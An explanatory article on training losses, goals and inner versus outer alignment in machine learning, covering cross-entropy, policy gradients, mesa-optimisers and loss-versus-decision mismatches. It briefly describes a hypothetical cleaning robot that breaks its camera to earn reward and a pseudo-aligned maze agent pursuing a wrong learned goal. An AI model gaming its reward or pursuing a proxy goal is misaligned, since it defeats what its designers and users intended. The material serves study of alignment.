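# Prediction and goals: why minimising a loss need not give an AI system the goal its makers intended

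## Prediction loss, goals, and the two alignment problems

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples, without engineers writing out the rules it will follow. Engineers choose a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure then changes the weights little by little, usually to lower the loss, a number that is high when the network does badly. For a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the loss measures how badly the network predicts the next piece of a text.

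Developers, however, want an assistant that answers truthfully, or an agent that books the right flight and leaves the rest of the calendar alone. Researchers disagree about whether training a network to a low loss gives it the aim its developers intended, or any aim. Understanding the disagreement requires knowing what the loss is, how it changes the weights, and what it would mean for a network to have a goal.

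### The loss of a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training then looks up the token that actually came next and charges a penalty: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. The cross-entropy loss is the average penalty over the text,

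$$L(\theta)=\frac{\ell_1+\ell_2+\dots+\ell_T}{T},\qquad \ell_t=-\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, $\ell_t$ for the penalty on that token and $T$ for the number of tokens.

If the model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69. The penalty is 1.39 for a probability of 0.25, 4.61 for a probability of 0.01, and zero for a probability of 1. Each halving of the probability adds 0.69. The probabilities given to other tokens affect the penalty only indirectly, because all the probabilities sum to 1 and any probability given to a wrong token is unavailable for the right one.

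The loss uses a logarithm because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and logarithms turn products into sums. A small difference in average loss can therefore mean a large difference in the probability of a long text. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, points out that lowering the loss per word by $\Delta L$ multiplies the probability of an $n$-word text by $e^{n\Delta L}$. For a text of 1,000 words, an improvement of 0.01 multiplies that probability by about 22,000.

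Which probabilities make the loss as low as possible? Take a coin that came up heads 17 times in 20 tosses, an example Hanada uses to introduce statistical fitting, and suppose that 85% is also the coin's true long-run rate. A predictor that gives heads the probability $q$ on every toss has an expected loss of

$$-0.85\log q - 0.15\log(1-q).$$

The expected loss is 0.69 at $q = 0.5$ and 0.42 at $q = 0.85$. It rises to 0.70 at $q = 0.99$, because each of the rare tails now adds a loss of 4.61. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the minimum is at exactly $q = 0.85$. A predictor scored this way does best by giving the true frequency, and does worse if it exaggerates its confidence or hedges.

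The same holds for any number of outcomes. Let $p$ be the true distribution and $q$ the model's. The difference between the model's expected loss and the expected loss of a model that outputs $p$ itself is

$$\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never negative. The logarithm is a concave function, so the average of $\log(q/p)$ under $p$ is at most the logarithm of the average of $q/p$, and that average is at most 1, whose logarithm is 0. The difference vanishes only when $q$ equals $p$.

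Two features of this minimum matter for everything that follows. It is usually above zero, since even a perfect predictor of the biased coin pays 0.42 a toss. And it sits at the frequencies of the data, whatever the data are like. If three in ten of the documents that open with a certain sentence go on to make a false claim, the model with the lowest loss gives that false claim a probability of 0.3. Hanada traces the tendency of language models to make things up partly to this: the objective favours a plausible continuation, which need not be a true one. (The proof is also about expected loss over the whole distribution. Training works on a finite sample, and a network that merely memorises its sample can score well there and badly on new text.)

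### Two ways of changing the weights

Training lowers the loss by means of its gradient, a list that gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. In supervised training, where the right answer is available for every example, the weights move a small step against the gradient:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. For a single token this amounts to

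$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

or in words: shift the weights in whatever direction makes the token in the text more probable.

Reinforcement learning, or RL, has no text to copy. The network produces an output $y$ in response to a prompt $x$, and a grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, assigns the output a score called the reward, $R(x,y)$. RL researchers call the output an action, and they call the network's distribution over outputs, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, its policy. The simplest policy-gradient rule is

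$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the two factors in the product. The gradient is the direction that makes the action more likely, and the multiplier measures how good the action was. The action becomes more likely in future if the multiplier is positive and less likely if it is negative. In practice, engineers usually subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward of the model's other attempts at the same prompt, so that only better-than-usual outputs become more likely.

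The rule increases expected reward, $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)R(x,y)$, by following an estimate of its gradient. Only $\pi_\theta$ depends on the weights, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The gradient of expected reward is therefore the average of $R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over the model's own outputs, and sampling outputs from the model gives an estimate of that average.

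A toy example shows how close the two rules are. Suppose a model has one weight, $\theta$, which starts at 0, and answers "yes" with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, initially 0.5. One step of supervised training on a text containing "yes", with a learning rate of 1, moves the weight to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62. Suppose instead that the model generates its own answer, and a grader gives "yes" a reward of 1 and "no" a reward of 0. The weight again moves to 0.5 if the model answers "yes" and stays at 0 if it answers "no".

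Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take this resemblance further in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*. They show that when rewards are only 0 or 1, the basic policy-gradient update is the same as ordinary likelihood training on the model's own successful outputs, with more weight on prompts where the model already succeeds often. They conclude that the split between the two kinds of training "is not fundamental", and they train small models on a running mixture of both. The two still differ in where their examples come from. A pretraining corpus stays fixed while the model changes. In RL the model generates its own examples and a grader decides which ones count, and training can settle on behaviour that no human author wrote down.

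### Which stage uses which rule

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, divide the training of a general-purpose model into pretraining, which produces a "base model", and post-training, which adapts the base model for use. Developers divide training further. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of six open models, describes a sequence of stages, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. The first stage, pretraining, uses web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data, and gives the model most of its knowledge. Mid-training, supervised fine-tuning and RL follow.

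All of these except RL use the prediction loss. Mid-training applies it to more carefully chosen text, and supervised fine-tuning applies it to demonstrations of good answers. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the objectives for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning as the same sum of log-probabilities over different data. The one common adjustment in fine-tuning is to leave the user's part of the conversation out of the loss, so the model learns to produce answers and not questions.

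The change of data greatly changes behaviour. Lambert notes that a base model asked for the capital of France may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if the question were the first line of a quiz. That can be a good prediction of how the text continues. A fine-tuned model replies that the capital is Paris.

RL is usually the last stage of training, and it takes two main forms. In RL from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its scores serve as the reward. In RL with verifiable rewards, a program checks the output, such as by running code against tests or comparing a mathematical answer with the known one. For a while, RL used only a small share of the processor time spent on training. Lambert puts the RL stage of DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, at 147,000 hours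 of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. Lambert adds that RL's share has grown a great deal since.

A deployed assistant is therefore trained on at least two criteria: how closely it matches text and how highly a grader rates its answers. "The loss" of such a system is shorthand for all of them.

### What a network optimises for

None of this settles what the finished network itself is doing. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) provides the standard vocabulary for that question. It distinguishes a system's purpose, which is what designers or a training process optimised it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for. Every trained system has a purpose, but whether it also has a goal is an open question in each case.

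Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well but runs no procedure for doing so. The person who designed it did the optimising earlier, by searching through possible designs and picking one that held. The same is generally true of an image classifier. Training selected it for low error, but it does not follow that the classifier is searching for anything. A planning program does search, because it works out what would happen under each of many candidate plans and picks the one that does best by some criterion.

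Hubinger and colleagues therefore define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs, so good results alone are not enough to show that it is one. The bottle cap does its job well but is not an optimiser, because it runs no search.

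- The *base objective* is the criterion by which training selects among possible networks. In pretraining it is the expected cross-entropy loss, and in RL it is the expected reward.
- A *mesa-optimiser* is a trained network that is itself an optimiser. (The prefix is meant as the opposite of "meta".) The term covers the network as a whole, and does not imply a little agent hiding in one part of it.
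- The *mesa-objective* is the criterion that a mesa-optimiser uses in its own search. No programmer writes it. It is whatever training happened to find that gave good results on the training examples.
- The *behavioural objective* is the objective that a system appears to pursue, judging from its behaviour alone. More formally, it is what a perfect method for inferring goals from behaviour would recover.

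Any system has a behavioural objective. Even a brick has one, which is to behave exactly as it does, but knowing this is useless. Saying that a system has a mesa-objective is a stronger claim, because it requires that the system is running a search and that the objective guides that search.

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to show that a base objective and a mesa-objective can differ. Natural selection favoured organisms that left many copies of their genes. Plants rely on fixed responses produced by selection, while humans plan. Few humans plan with the frequency of their genes in mind, and some decide to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues call this an "evocative analogy" and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. It does establish that a selection process can produce a planner whose aims differ from the selection criterion. It provides no estimate of how often gradient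 descent would do the same, which depends partly on whether internal search helps with the training task.

The definition's proposers acknowledge a weakness in it. They assume that a system that searches will show coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for that. A broader notion, goal-directed behaviour, avoids the problem. Behaviour is goal-directed if a system selects it because it brings about some outcome, and if it changes when circumstances change so as still to bring that outcome about. A commuter who takes another road to the station when the usual one is closed is goal-directed in this sense, but a bottle cap is not, because when it cracks it does nothing about the leak. We can therefore ask whether a system is goal-directed without first settling whether anything inside it counts as a search.

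### Outer and inner alignment

*Outer alignment* is agreement between the base objective and what the designers want, and *inner alignment* is agreement between the mesa-objective and the base objective. If either fails, the system may not pursue the goal its designers intended.

A hypothetical example retold by Hanada shows a failure of outer alignment. Designers reward a cleaning robot whenever its camera detects no rubbish, and the robot breaks the camera. This behaviour scores perfectly on the base objective, but the designers chose the wrong objective.

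Inner alignment can fail even when the base objective is right. The problem arises only if training produces a mesa-optimiser, and Hubinger and colleagues say developers might avoid it by preventing mesa-optimisers from arising. If developers can't do that, they need to solve both the outer and inner alignment problems to give the network the objective they intended. Some researchers think this two-part division is a mistake because it assumes that a network's goal should be a copy of its loss.

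### A maze in which every door is red

The standard illustration of an inner failure is a small thought experiment from the same 2019 paper. An RL agent learns to find its way through mazes, and receives a reward of 1 if it reaches a door and 0 otherwise. The designers want it to reach doors, so the base objective is correct. As it happens, every door in the training mazes is red, and nothing else in them is. Two objectives then fit the training equally well:

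$$O_{\text{base}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the agent reached a door}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad O_{\text{alt}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the agent reached something red}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Now put the agent in a maze where the door is blue and some red object stands elsewhere.

| Where the agent ends up | $O_{\text{base}}$ (door) | $O_{\text{alt}}$ (red) |
|---|---|---|
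| Training maze, at the red door | 1 | 1 |
| Training maze, anywhere else | 0 | 0 |
| New maze, at the blue door | 1 | 0 |
| New maze, at the red object | 0 | 1 |

On the training mazes the two columns are identical. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things can take the same paths and collect the same rewards, and the reward is the only term in the policy-gradient rule that reflects what the designers want. No amount of further training in the same mazes will separate them. If training produces one rather than the other, the cause is something besides the reward, such as the starting weights or how easy colour is to detect compared with shape.

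Hubinger and colleagues call the agent that goes on to the blue door robustly aligned, and the one that heads for the red object pseudo-aligned. An agent might also have learned nothing that transfers, and wander around the new maze. The pseudo-aligned agent still navigates the maze efficiently, but to the wrong place, which makes its failure worse than an ordinary malfunction. Experimenters have since trained real agents that fail in much this way.

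Adding a few blue doors to the training mazes would rule out the red-seeking objective. It would leave others, such as reaching whatever ends the episode, and designers can only rule out the alternatives they have thought of. The agent might also have no mesa-objective at all, only a learned habit of turning towards red patches without comparing routes. Its training score would again be the same, and an onlooker watching it in the new maze would probably conclude that its goal was to reach red things.

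In one respect, a language model's prediction loss constrains the model more tightly than the maze does. For each context in the data, exactly one set of probabilities minimises cross-entropy, so two models that both reach the minimum must agree there. They may still disagree on contexts that the data never contained. The loss also does not depend on how a model arrives at its probabilities. A model could use learned associations, simulate the person writing, or run an internal search directed at some end, and it would get the same score for the same output.

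The five main views disagree about whether a network pursues any goal once training has made it very good at predicting and, if it does, what determined that goal.

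## Where a loss and the intended goal come apart

A system can reach a low loss and still not do what its designers intended, whether or not it has any goals of its own. Often the loss itself is at fault, which is called a failure of outer alignment. The training data may contain mistakes, or the loss may weight errors by how common they are and ignore how much they matter. Engineers may also minimise a convenient substitute for what they care about, or score forecasts when people need decisions.

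### Mistakes in the data

Suppose 70% of the replies to a forum question are wrong, and they all make the same mistake. The model with the lowest cross-entropy gives the wrong reply a probability of 0.7 and has an expected loss of 0.61. A model that gave the right reply a probability of 0.99 would have an expected loss of 3.23, and training would push it back towards the error. A larger network or more data of the same kind would only bring the model closer to 0.7.

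The answers users see also depend on how developers turn the model's probabilities into replies. If the model picks replies at random in proportion to their probabilities, it is wrong 70% of the time, whereas if it always gives the most probable reply, it is wrong every time. But if the forum's errors were spread over seven wrong replies at 10% each, the right reply would be the most probable, at 30%, and a model that always gave the most probable reply would always be right.

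Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) point out in *Alignment via Generalization* that the same problem arises in driving. Engineers can train a self-driving car by imitation, so that the network learns to give high probability to the paths human drivers took. Many drivers roll through stop signs, although the law requires a full stop. A perfect imitator would roll through as often as human drivers do.

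### Rare errors that matter

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also compare two imitation-trained models, A and B. On a wide road, people drive a little to the left or right of one another, so a model must spread its probability over many acceptable paths, and small errors in that spread slightly increase its loss. A makes smaller errors here than B. But when a rare hazard appears, A gives a 50% probability to steering round it and 50% to hitting it, while B is more likely to steer round it. A can have the lower average loss even though it is far more dangerous.

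In an invented example, a hazard turns up in one situation in 100,000, and human drivers always steer round it. Model A's even split gives it a loss of 0.69 on each hazard, which adds 0.000007 to its average loss. If A's average loss on ordinary roads is 0.001 lower than B's, that advantage is more than a hundred times the loss the hazards add.

This gap, unlike the one caused by bad data, would close if training reached the lowest possible loss, because a perfect imitator would also copy what people do in emergencies. Real networks have limited capacity and finite data, so they make errors somewhere, and errors on rare events add little to the loss. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a similar effect in models that predict images. A small model may reproduce the background but miss a small moving object, because the background covers more pixels.

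### Convenient stand-ins

Someone who trains a classifier usually wants it to make few mistakes. The obvious loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, known as the zero-one loss. But a tiny change in the weights rarely changes any answer, so the gradient is almost always zero and training has nothing to follow. Engineers therefore minimise something smoother. If the true label $c$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and the classifier outputs a score $s$, the hinge loss is

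$$\max\{0,\;1-cs\}.$$

It falls steadily as the score moves towards the correct side, and reaches zero once the score is right by a margin of 1.

The two losses can rank classifiers differently. Suppose two classifiers each label ten images. The first gets nine right by enough to incur no hinge loss and one badly wrong, with $cs=-9$, so its average hinge loss is 1.0. The second gets six right by enough to incur no hinge loss and four narrowly wrong, with $cs=-0.1$ each time, so its average is 0.44. The second classifier has the lower hinge loss even though it makes four times as many mistakes.

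Statisticians understand this gap better than the other gaps. They have proved that the hinge loss is consistent with the zero-one loss, which means that, given full knowledge of the data distribution and no limit on the form of the classifier, any classifier that minimises the hinge loss also minimises the zero-one loss. The problem again arises with classifiers that don't reach the minimum hinge loss.

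### Good forecasts and bad decisions

Suppose option A will pay 10 and option B will pay 9. Two models predict the payoffs, and a user picks the option with the higher prediction.

| | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Squared error | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 9.4 | 9.6 | 0.72 | B | 9 |
| Model 2 | 14 | 6 | 25 | A | 10 |

Model 1 has a far lower error but leads to the worse choice, because only the order of the predictions affects the decision and Model 1's small errors happen to reverse it. Any model with a squared error below 0.5 would lead to choosing A, since the smallest error that makes the options look equal is 0.5, from predicting 9.5 for both. That threshold depends on how close the two payoffs are, which the designer usually doesn't know in advance.

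Accuracy has an advantage that the table doesn't show. If A now has a fee of 3, it is worth 7 and B is the better choice. Subtracting the fee from Model 1's prediction gives 6.4 for A and 9.6 for B, so the user correctly picks B. Model 2 gives 11 and 6, so the user wrongly stays with A. Model 1 contained information that was still useful after the decision changed, even though Model 2 was better for the original one.

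Planners in fields such as delivery routing often predict unknown costs and then hand the predictions to a solver that finds the cheapest plan. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed training the predictor on the cost of the resulting plan. If $c$ is the list of true costs, $\hat c$ the prediction and $w^*(\hat c)$ the plan that the solver picks, their loss is

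$$c^\top w^*(\hat c) - c^\top w^*(c),$$

the extra cost compared with the best plan. For Model 1 above, the equivalent loss is 1, and for Model 2 it is 0.

They illustrate the idea with 20 data points and two roads. The cost of each road follows a curve, but the predictor has to use straight lines. Lines fitted by squared error follow the costs closely but cross in the wrong place, so the driver takes the wrong road over a range of conditions. Lines fitted to the decision loss are very poor estimates of the costs, but they cross in the right place and pick the lower-cost road for all 20 points.

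The decision loss is hard to minimise because it jumps whenever the solver switches plans, so Elmachtoub and Grigas minimise a smoother upper bound on it. In the simplest two-class case, the decision loss is the zero-one loss and the upper bound is the hinge loss. Minimising the upper bound instead creates a new gap, between that bound and the decision loss, but it is more manageable than the original one. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) proves limits on how much avoidable decision loss can remain once the upper bound is close to its minimum.

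### Objective mismatch

The same problem occurs in model-based RL, where an agent learns to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions and then plans with those predictions. Training fits the predictions to what happened next, but the agent plans for high reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

Researchers collected 1,000 models of a simulated pole balancing on a cart and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah. Models that predicted expert runs more accurately tended to lead to more reward. But accuracy over the whole range of possible states had no clear relationship with reward, which makes sense if most of those states never come up during the task.

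Another experiment started from a pole-balancing model that earned a reward of 176 out of a maximum of about 180. Lambert and colleagues searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its weights, that would lower the reward without lowering the model's likelihood score, a measure of how well it predicts. They got the reward down to 98, and the likelihood score improved slightly. The result shows that an accurate model can be a poor basis for choosing actions. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the researchers were deliberately looking for one.

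There is a theorem that links the two goals, but it is weak. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, quote a bound on the error in a policy's predicted total reward. Its first term is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the world and the model, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step, and $\gamma$ is the factor that discounts later rewards. (A second term grows as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data.) With $R_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, total reward cannot exceed 100, and the number multiplying $\sqrt\epsilon$ is about 14,000. To guarantee an error below 1, $\epsilon$ would have to be under about five billionths. Perfect prediction would be enough, but the theorem offers very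 little reassurance about a model that is merely good.

Wei and colleagues found 46 papers proposing remedies. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training data near the best path, which helped when data were scarce but requires already knowing that path. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, derived a single objective for the model and the policy. An algorithm loosely based on it performed about as well as earlier methods, and better on some hard exploration tasks. However, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) notes that a model accurate only where the current policy goes is often acceptable for a single task but becomes a serious problem when the environment changes.

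### When training on the decision helps

Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial on the field, confirms that better predictions do not in general produce better decisions. Whether designers should train on the decision depends on whether the chosen family of models can represent the truth, which straight lines could not do in the example of the two roads.

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) reports that when the model family contains the true distribution and data are plentiful, fitting the probabilities first and optimising afterwards works better than training directly on the quality of the resulting decisions. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to families that are only approximately right, which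 is usually the case. Training on decision quality works better when the family is clearly wrong, but ordinary likelihood fitting can still work better when the family is nearly right.

*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) shows that, in the problems it analyses, the gradient of the decision cost is the squared-error gradient without the parts that can't affect the decision. Removing those parts is useful when a model has to sacrifice accuracy somewhere, but less useful when the model is flexible enough to get everything right.

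### A correctly weighted loss can still backfire

A natural fix for a loss that ignores how much errors matter is to multiply each error by how harmful it is. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Misaligned by Design*, using chest X-rays and assuming that the relative harm of each kind of error was known. Suppose that missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. They trained one network on a loss that weighted pneumonia images 99 times as heavily as the others. They trained another on the ordinary loss and applied the weights afterwards, multiplying each class's predicted probability by its weight and rescaling so that the probabilities added up to 1.

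They then judged both by their *weighted* loss on test images. They repeated the comparison for other lung and heart conditions and for everyday pictures from the CIFAR datasets, with five training runs for each method.

| Class given 99 times the weight | Weights used in training | Weights applied afterwards | Reduction in weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
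| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

Training on the weighted loss gave a worse average score on that same loss every time. The two methods' runs overlapped only for infiltration.

Autor and colleagues, who are economists, explain this by separating two jobs that a loss does. It determines what the network should output given what it has learned, and it also determines how strongly training pushes the network to learn more. Weights get the first job right and can weaken the second. Consider patients who each have a 50% chance of pneumonia, and a feature of the X-ray that would divide them into a group at 90% and an equal group at 10%. Under the ordinary loss, learning that feature reduces the expected loss from 0.69 to 0.33. With weights of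 99 to 1, scaled to average 1, it reduces the loss from 0.056 to 0.039. The network was already giving pneumonia a probability of 0.99, and would still give it 0.92 for the low-risk group, so the distinction hardly affects its score. (Very close to zero risk the effect reverses, and weighting sharpens the push to tell cases apart.)

A simpler explanation is that heavy weights make training depend on a few images and waste the rest. Autor and colleagues doubt this because, if it were right, unweighted training would do better even without the later correction, and it doesn't. Their argument isn't decisive, because the probabilities that minimise the weighted loss differ from those that unweighted training estimates, so uncorrected probabilities would score badly under either explanation.

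The effect on diagnoses was also smaller than that on the loss. The score for final classifications rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia and did not change for cardiomegaly or infiltration. The results still fit the findings on predict-then-optimise methods, since a large neural network is a flexible model and applying the weights afterwards is a form of estimating first and optimising later. They also show that the loss that best expresses a goal may not be the best one to train on. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objects more broadly to calling any loss "aligned".

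### Many requirements in place of one loss

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose giving up on a single loss. Designers would write a large collection of requirements, which they call proxies, each with its own loss, its own data and a threshold for acceptable performance. If $r_i(h)$ is the average loss of a model $h$ on the data for requirement $i$, and $\tau_i$ is the threshold, the aim is to find a model that minimises

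$$\Pr_i\left[\,r_i(h)>\tau_i\,\right],$$

the probability of failing a randomly chosen requirement, under whatever distribution over requirements the designers have set.

For a self-driving car, one requirement might limit the imitation loss on ordinary roads, and another might limit collisions in a set of hazardous situations. A third could require full stops at stop signs, regardless of what human drivers do. Once the car imitates people well enough on ordinary roads, imitating them more closely there has no further benefit, so it can't make up for hitting obstacles.

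Designers can also keep some requirements out of training and use them to test the finished model. Suppose the model passes every requirement in a fresh random sample of 120, with 35 examples each, or 4,200 examples in total. By a known theorem, designers can then rule out, with 95% confidence, that it misses more than 5% of requirements by more than 0.1 (on a loss from 0 to 1). This test takes few examples, but 0.1 is a large margin if the loss is the probability of a collision. For a margin of 0.001, the same formula gives about 42 million examples.

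The 5% is also a problem because the objective counts failed requirements by their share of the distribution. A model can therefore pass while failing the most important requirement, unless someone has given that requirement enough weight. Frequency and importance still conflict, but now in the requirements rather than the examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that every guarantee is relative to the chosen distribution. They suggest that an AI system could help write the requirements, but warn that it might share blind spots with the model it is testing.

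To train such a model, they adapt a method called boosting:

1. Train a model on a weighted average of the requirements' losses.
2. Measure on fresh examples how far the model is from each threshold.
3. Increase the weight of the requirements it does worst on, and train again.

The final system picks one of the resulting models at random each time it is used. The proof assumes that some single model meets every requirement by some margin, and that each round of training gets close to the best possible result for its weights. With 100 requirements and a net margin of 0.1, the theorem shows that about 24,000 rounds are sufficient, each with its own training run. The guarantee covers only the average over the models, so an individual model may still be unsafe.

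*Misaligned by Design* casts doubt on the assumption about training, because networks trained with lopsided weights did worse on the weighted loss than networks trained without them. The proof also covers only the requirements used in training, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a model must learn from before it will meet new ones. Better requirements would rule out some networks but still not determine which one training produces, because networks with equally low loss can work differently inside and behave differently in new situations, as Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *You Are What You Eat*.

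## The view that prediction without a goal is limited

Better data, a better loss or a longer list of requirements can make a network's predictions more useful, but some researchers think they leave the main limitation of a predictive system in place. In their view, prediction gives a system *structure*, which is knowledge of the regularities in its data and of the world behind them, but not *direction*, which is a way to rank outcomes as better or worse and so choose between actions.

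The best-known advocate of this view is Richard Sutton, a founder of RL research who won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Sutton made the case in September 2025 in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton – Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*. (LLMs are large language models.)

### Sutton's argument

Patel suggested that language models have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this is not a substantive goal, because predicting incoming tokens does not influence them or anything else.

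1. A goal is something a system tries to bring about. A predictor in training brings nothing about, since the next token is the same whatever probability the predictor gave it.
2. An action is right or wrong only in relation to a goal. In RL, the right action is the one that leads to reward. If a system has no goal, it can say one thing or another, and neither is the right thing to say.
3. A system can learn from its normal activity only if something in that activity shows how well it did. A deployed language model says something, and nothing afterwards tells it what it should have said.
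4. The training text records what people said. A system that fits this text can predict what a person would say, which is different from predicting what will happen.
5. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. A system that only predicts text is therefore not intelligent, and it is the wrong place to start building one that is.

The first step is true of pretraining but not of deployment. When a chatbot writes a reply, each token it produces becomes part of the context for the next one, and a user may act on the result. Sutton accepted something like this slightly earlier in the interview, when he described the next token as what the model should say and therefore as an action. A more defensible first step is that a deployed model does act, but pretraining never scored it on the consequences of its actions.

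On the third step, Patel objected that models do adjust to surprises. A model working on a mathematics problem will often write that its approach is failing and try another. Sutton meant a more lasting change. An unexpected reply from a user does not change the model's weights, so the model will be just as wrong in the next conversation.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. The training text includes ships' logs, laboratory results, chess games and the output of computer programs. To predict the line that follows a program's source code and the word "output", a model has to predict what the program does, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But Sutton is right that such records can mislead anyone who wants to act on them. Suppose doctors give a mild drug to mild cases, 90% of whom recover, and a strong drug to severe cases, 50% of whom recover. If the records leave out severity, the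 most accurate prediction from them is that 90% of patients given the mild drug will recover. If a hospital then gave everyone the mild drug, fewer than 90% would recover, because some of the patients would be severe cases. The hospital needs to know what would happen if it chose drugs differently, but the records only show what happened when doctors chose them according to severity.

Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner, also wants systems that predict the results of actions. Brown University (2026) reported his view that such a model can be used for planning and that the language-model approach is essentially a dead end. But even with a perfect model of what each action would cause, a planner still needs a goal to choose between actions.

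### The missing value term

Let $p(o\mid a)$ be the probability of outcome $o$ if someone takes action $a$, and let $v(o)$ be how good that outcome is. The best action is

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o p(o\mid a)\,v(o).$$

A predictive model supplies $p$. It doesn't supply $v$, and without $v$ there is nothing to maximise.

No improvement in the forecasts can make up for this. Take any two actions, $a$ and $b$, that lead to different distributions over outcomes, and suppose that someone's values happen to be $v(o)=p(o\mid a)-p(o\mid b)$. For that person, $a$ is better than $b$ by

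$$\sum_o \left[p(o\mid a)-p(o\mid b)\right]^2,$$

which is always positive. Reverse the sign of $v$, and $b$ is better by the same amount. Whatever the forecasts are, some values favour $a$ and others favour $b$. (With more than two actions, the forecasts alone can rule out very little. They can show that an action is never strictly the best if its outcomes are an exact mixture of what the other actions offer.)

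Suppose treatment A cures 90% of patients in ten days, treatment B cures 60% in two days, and neither helps the patients it doesn't cure. Two patients see the same forecasts. One is retired and doesn't much mind the wait, and the other is a singer with a concert in three days.

| | Value of a cure in two days | Value of a cure in ten days | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
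| Retired patient | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 6.0 | A |
| Singer | 10 | 3 | 2.7 | 6.0 | B |

Neither patient is wrong about the facts. A is the better choice for anyone who values a slow cure at more than two-thirds of a fast one, and B is better for everyone else.

A model could also predict what each patient values. This helps, but it is another prediction and does not select a treatment. The model could predict the values of the hospital's accountant equally well, so something else has to determine that the patient's values should guide the choice.

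The formula leaves out the fact that language models also learn to predict people's choices. A model trained on medical notes learns which treatments doctors chose as well as what happened after each one, so sampling from it will produce a prescription. The doctors' aims affected what they wrote, so the prescription will usually be sensible by their standards. A text predictor's output therefore reflects the aims of many writers who wanted different things, weighted only by how often each kind of writer appears in a given context.

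### Beliefs and desires

David Hume made a version of this argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), arguing that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Believing that a medicine cures fevers won't make you take it unless you also want to be rid of your fever.

Elizabeth Anscombe gave the best-known illustration in *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in what he bought, whereas if the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the detective's list. John Searle, in *Intentionality* (1983), called this difference *direction of fit*. A belief should match the world, and a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it.

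Pretraining has the detective's direction of fit, because when the prediction and the text disagree, training changes the model and not the text. This supports Sutton's claim about training, but it doesn't show that the trained model's outputs can only serve as records. A detective who had followed enough shoppers could write a plausible shopping list, and someone could use it to shop as well as they could use any other list.

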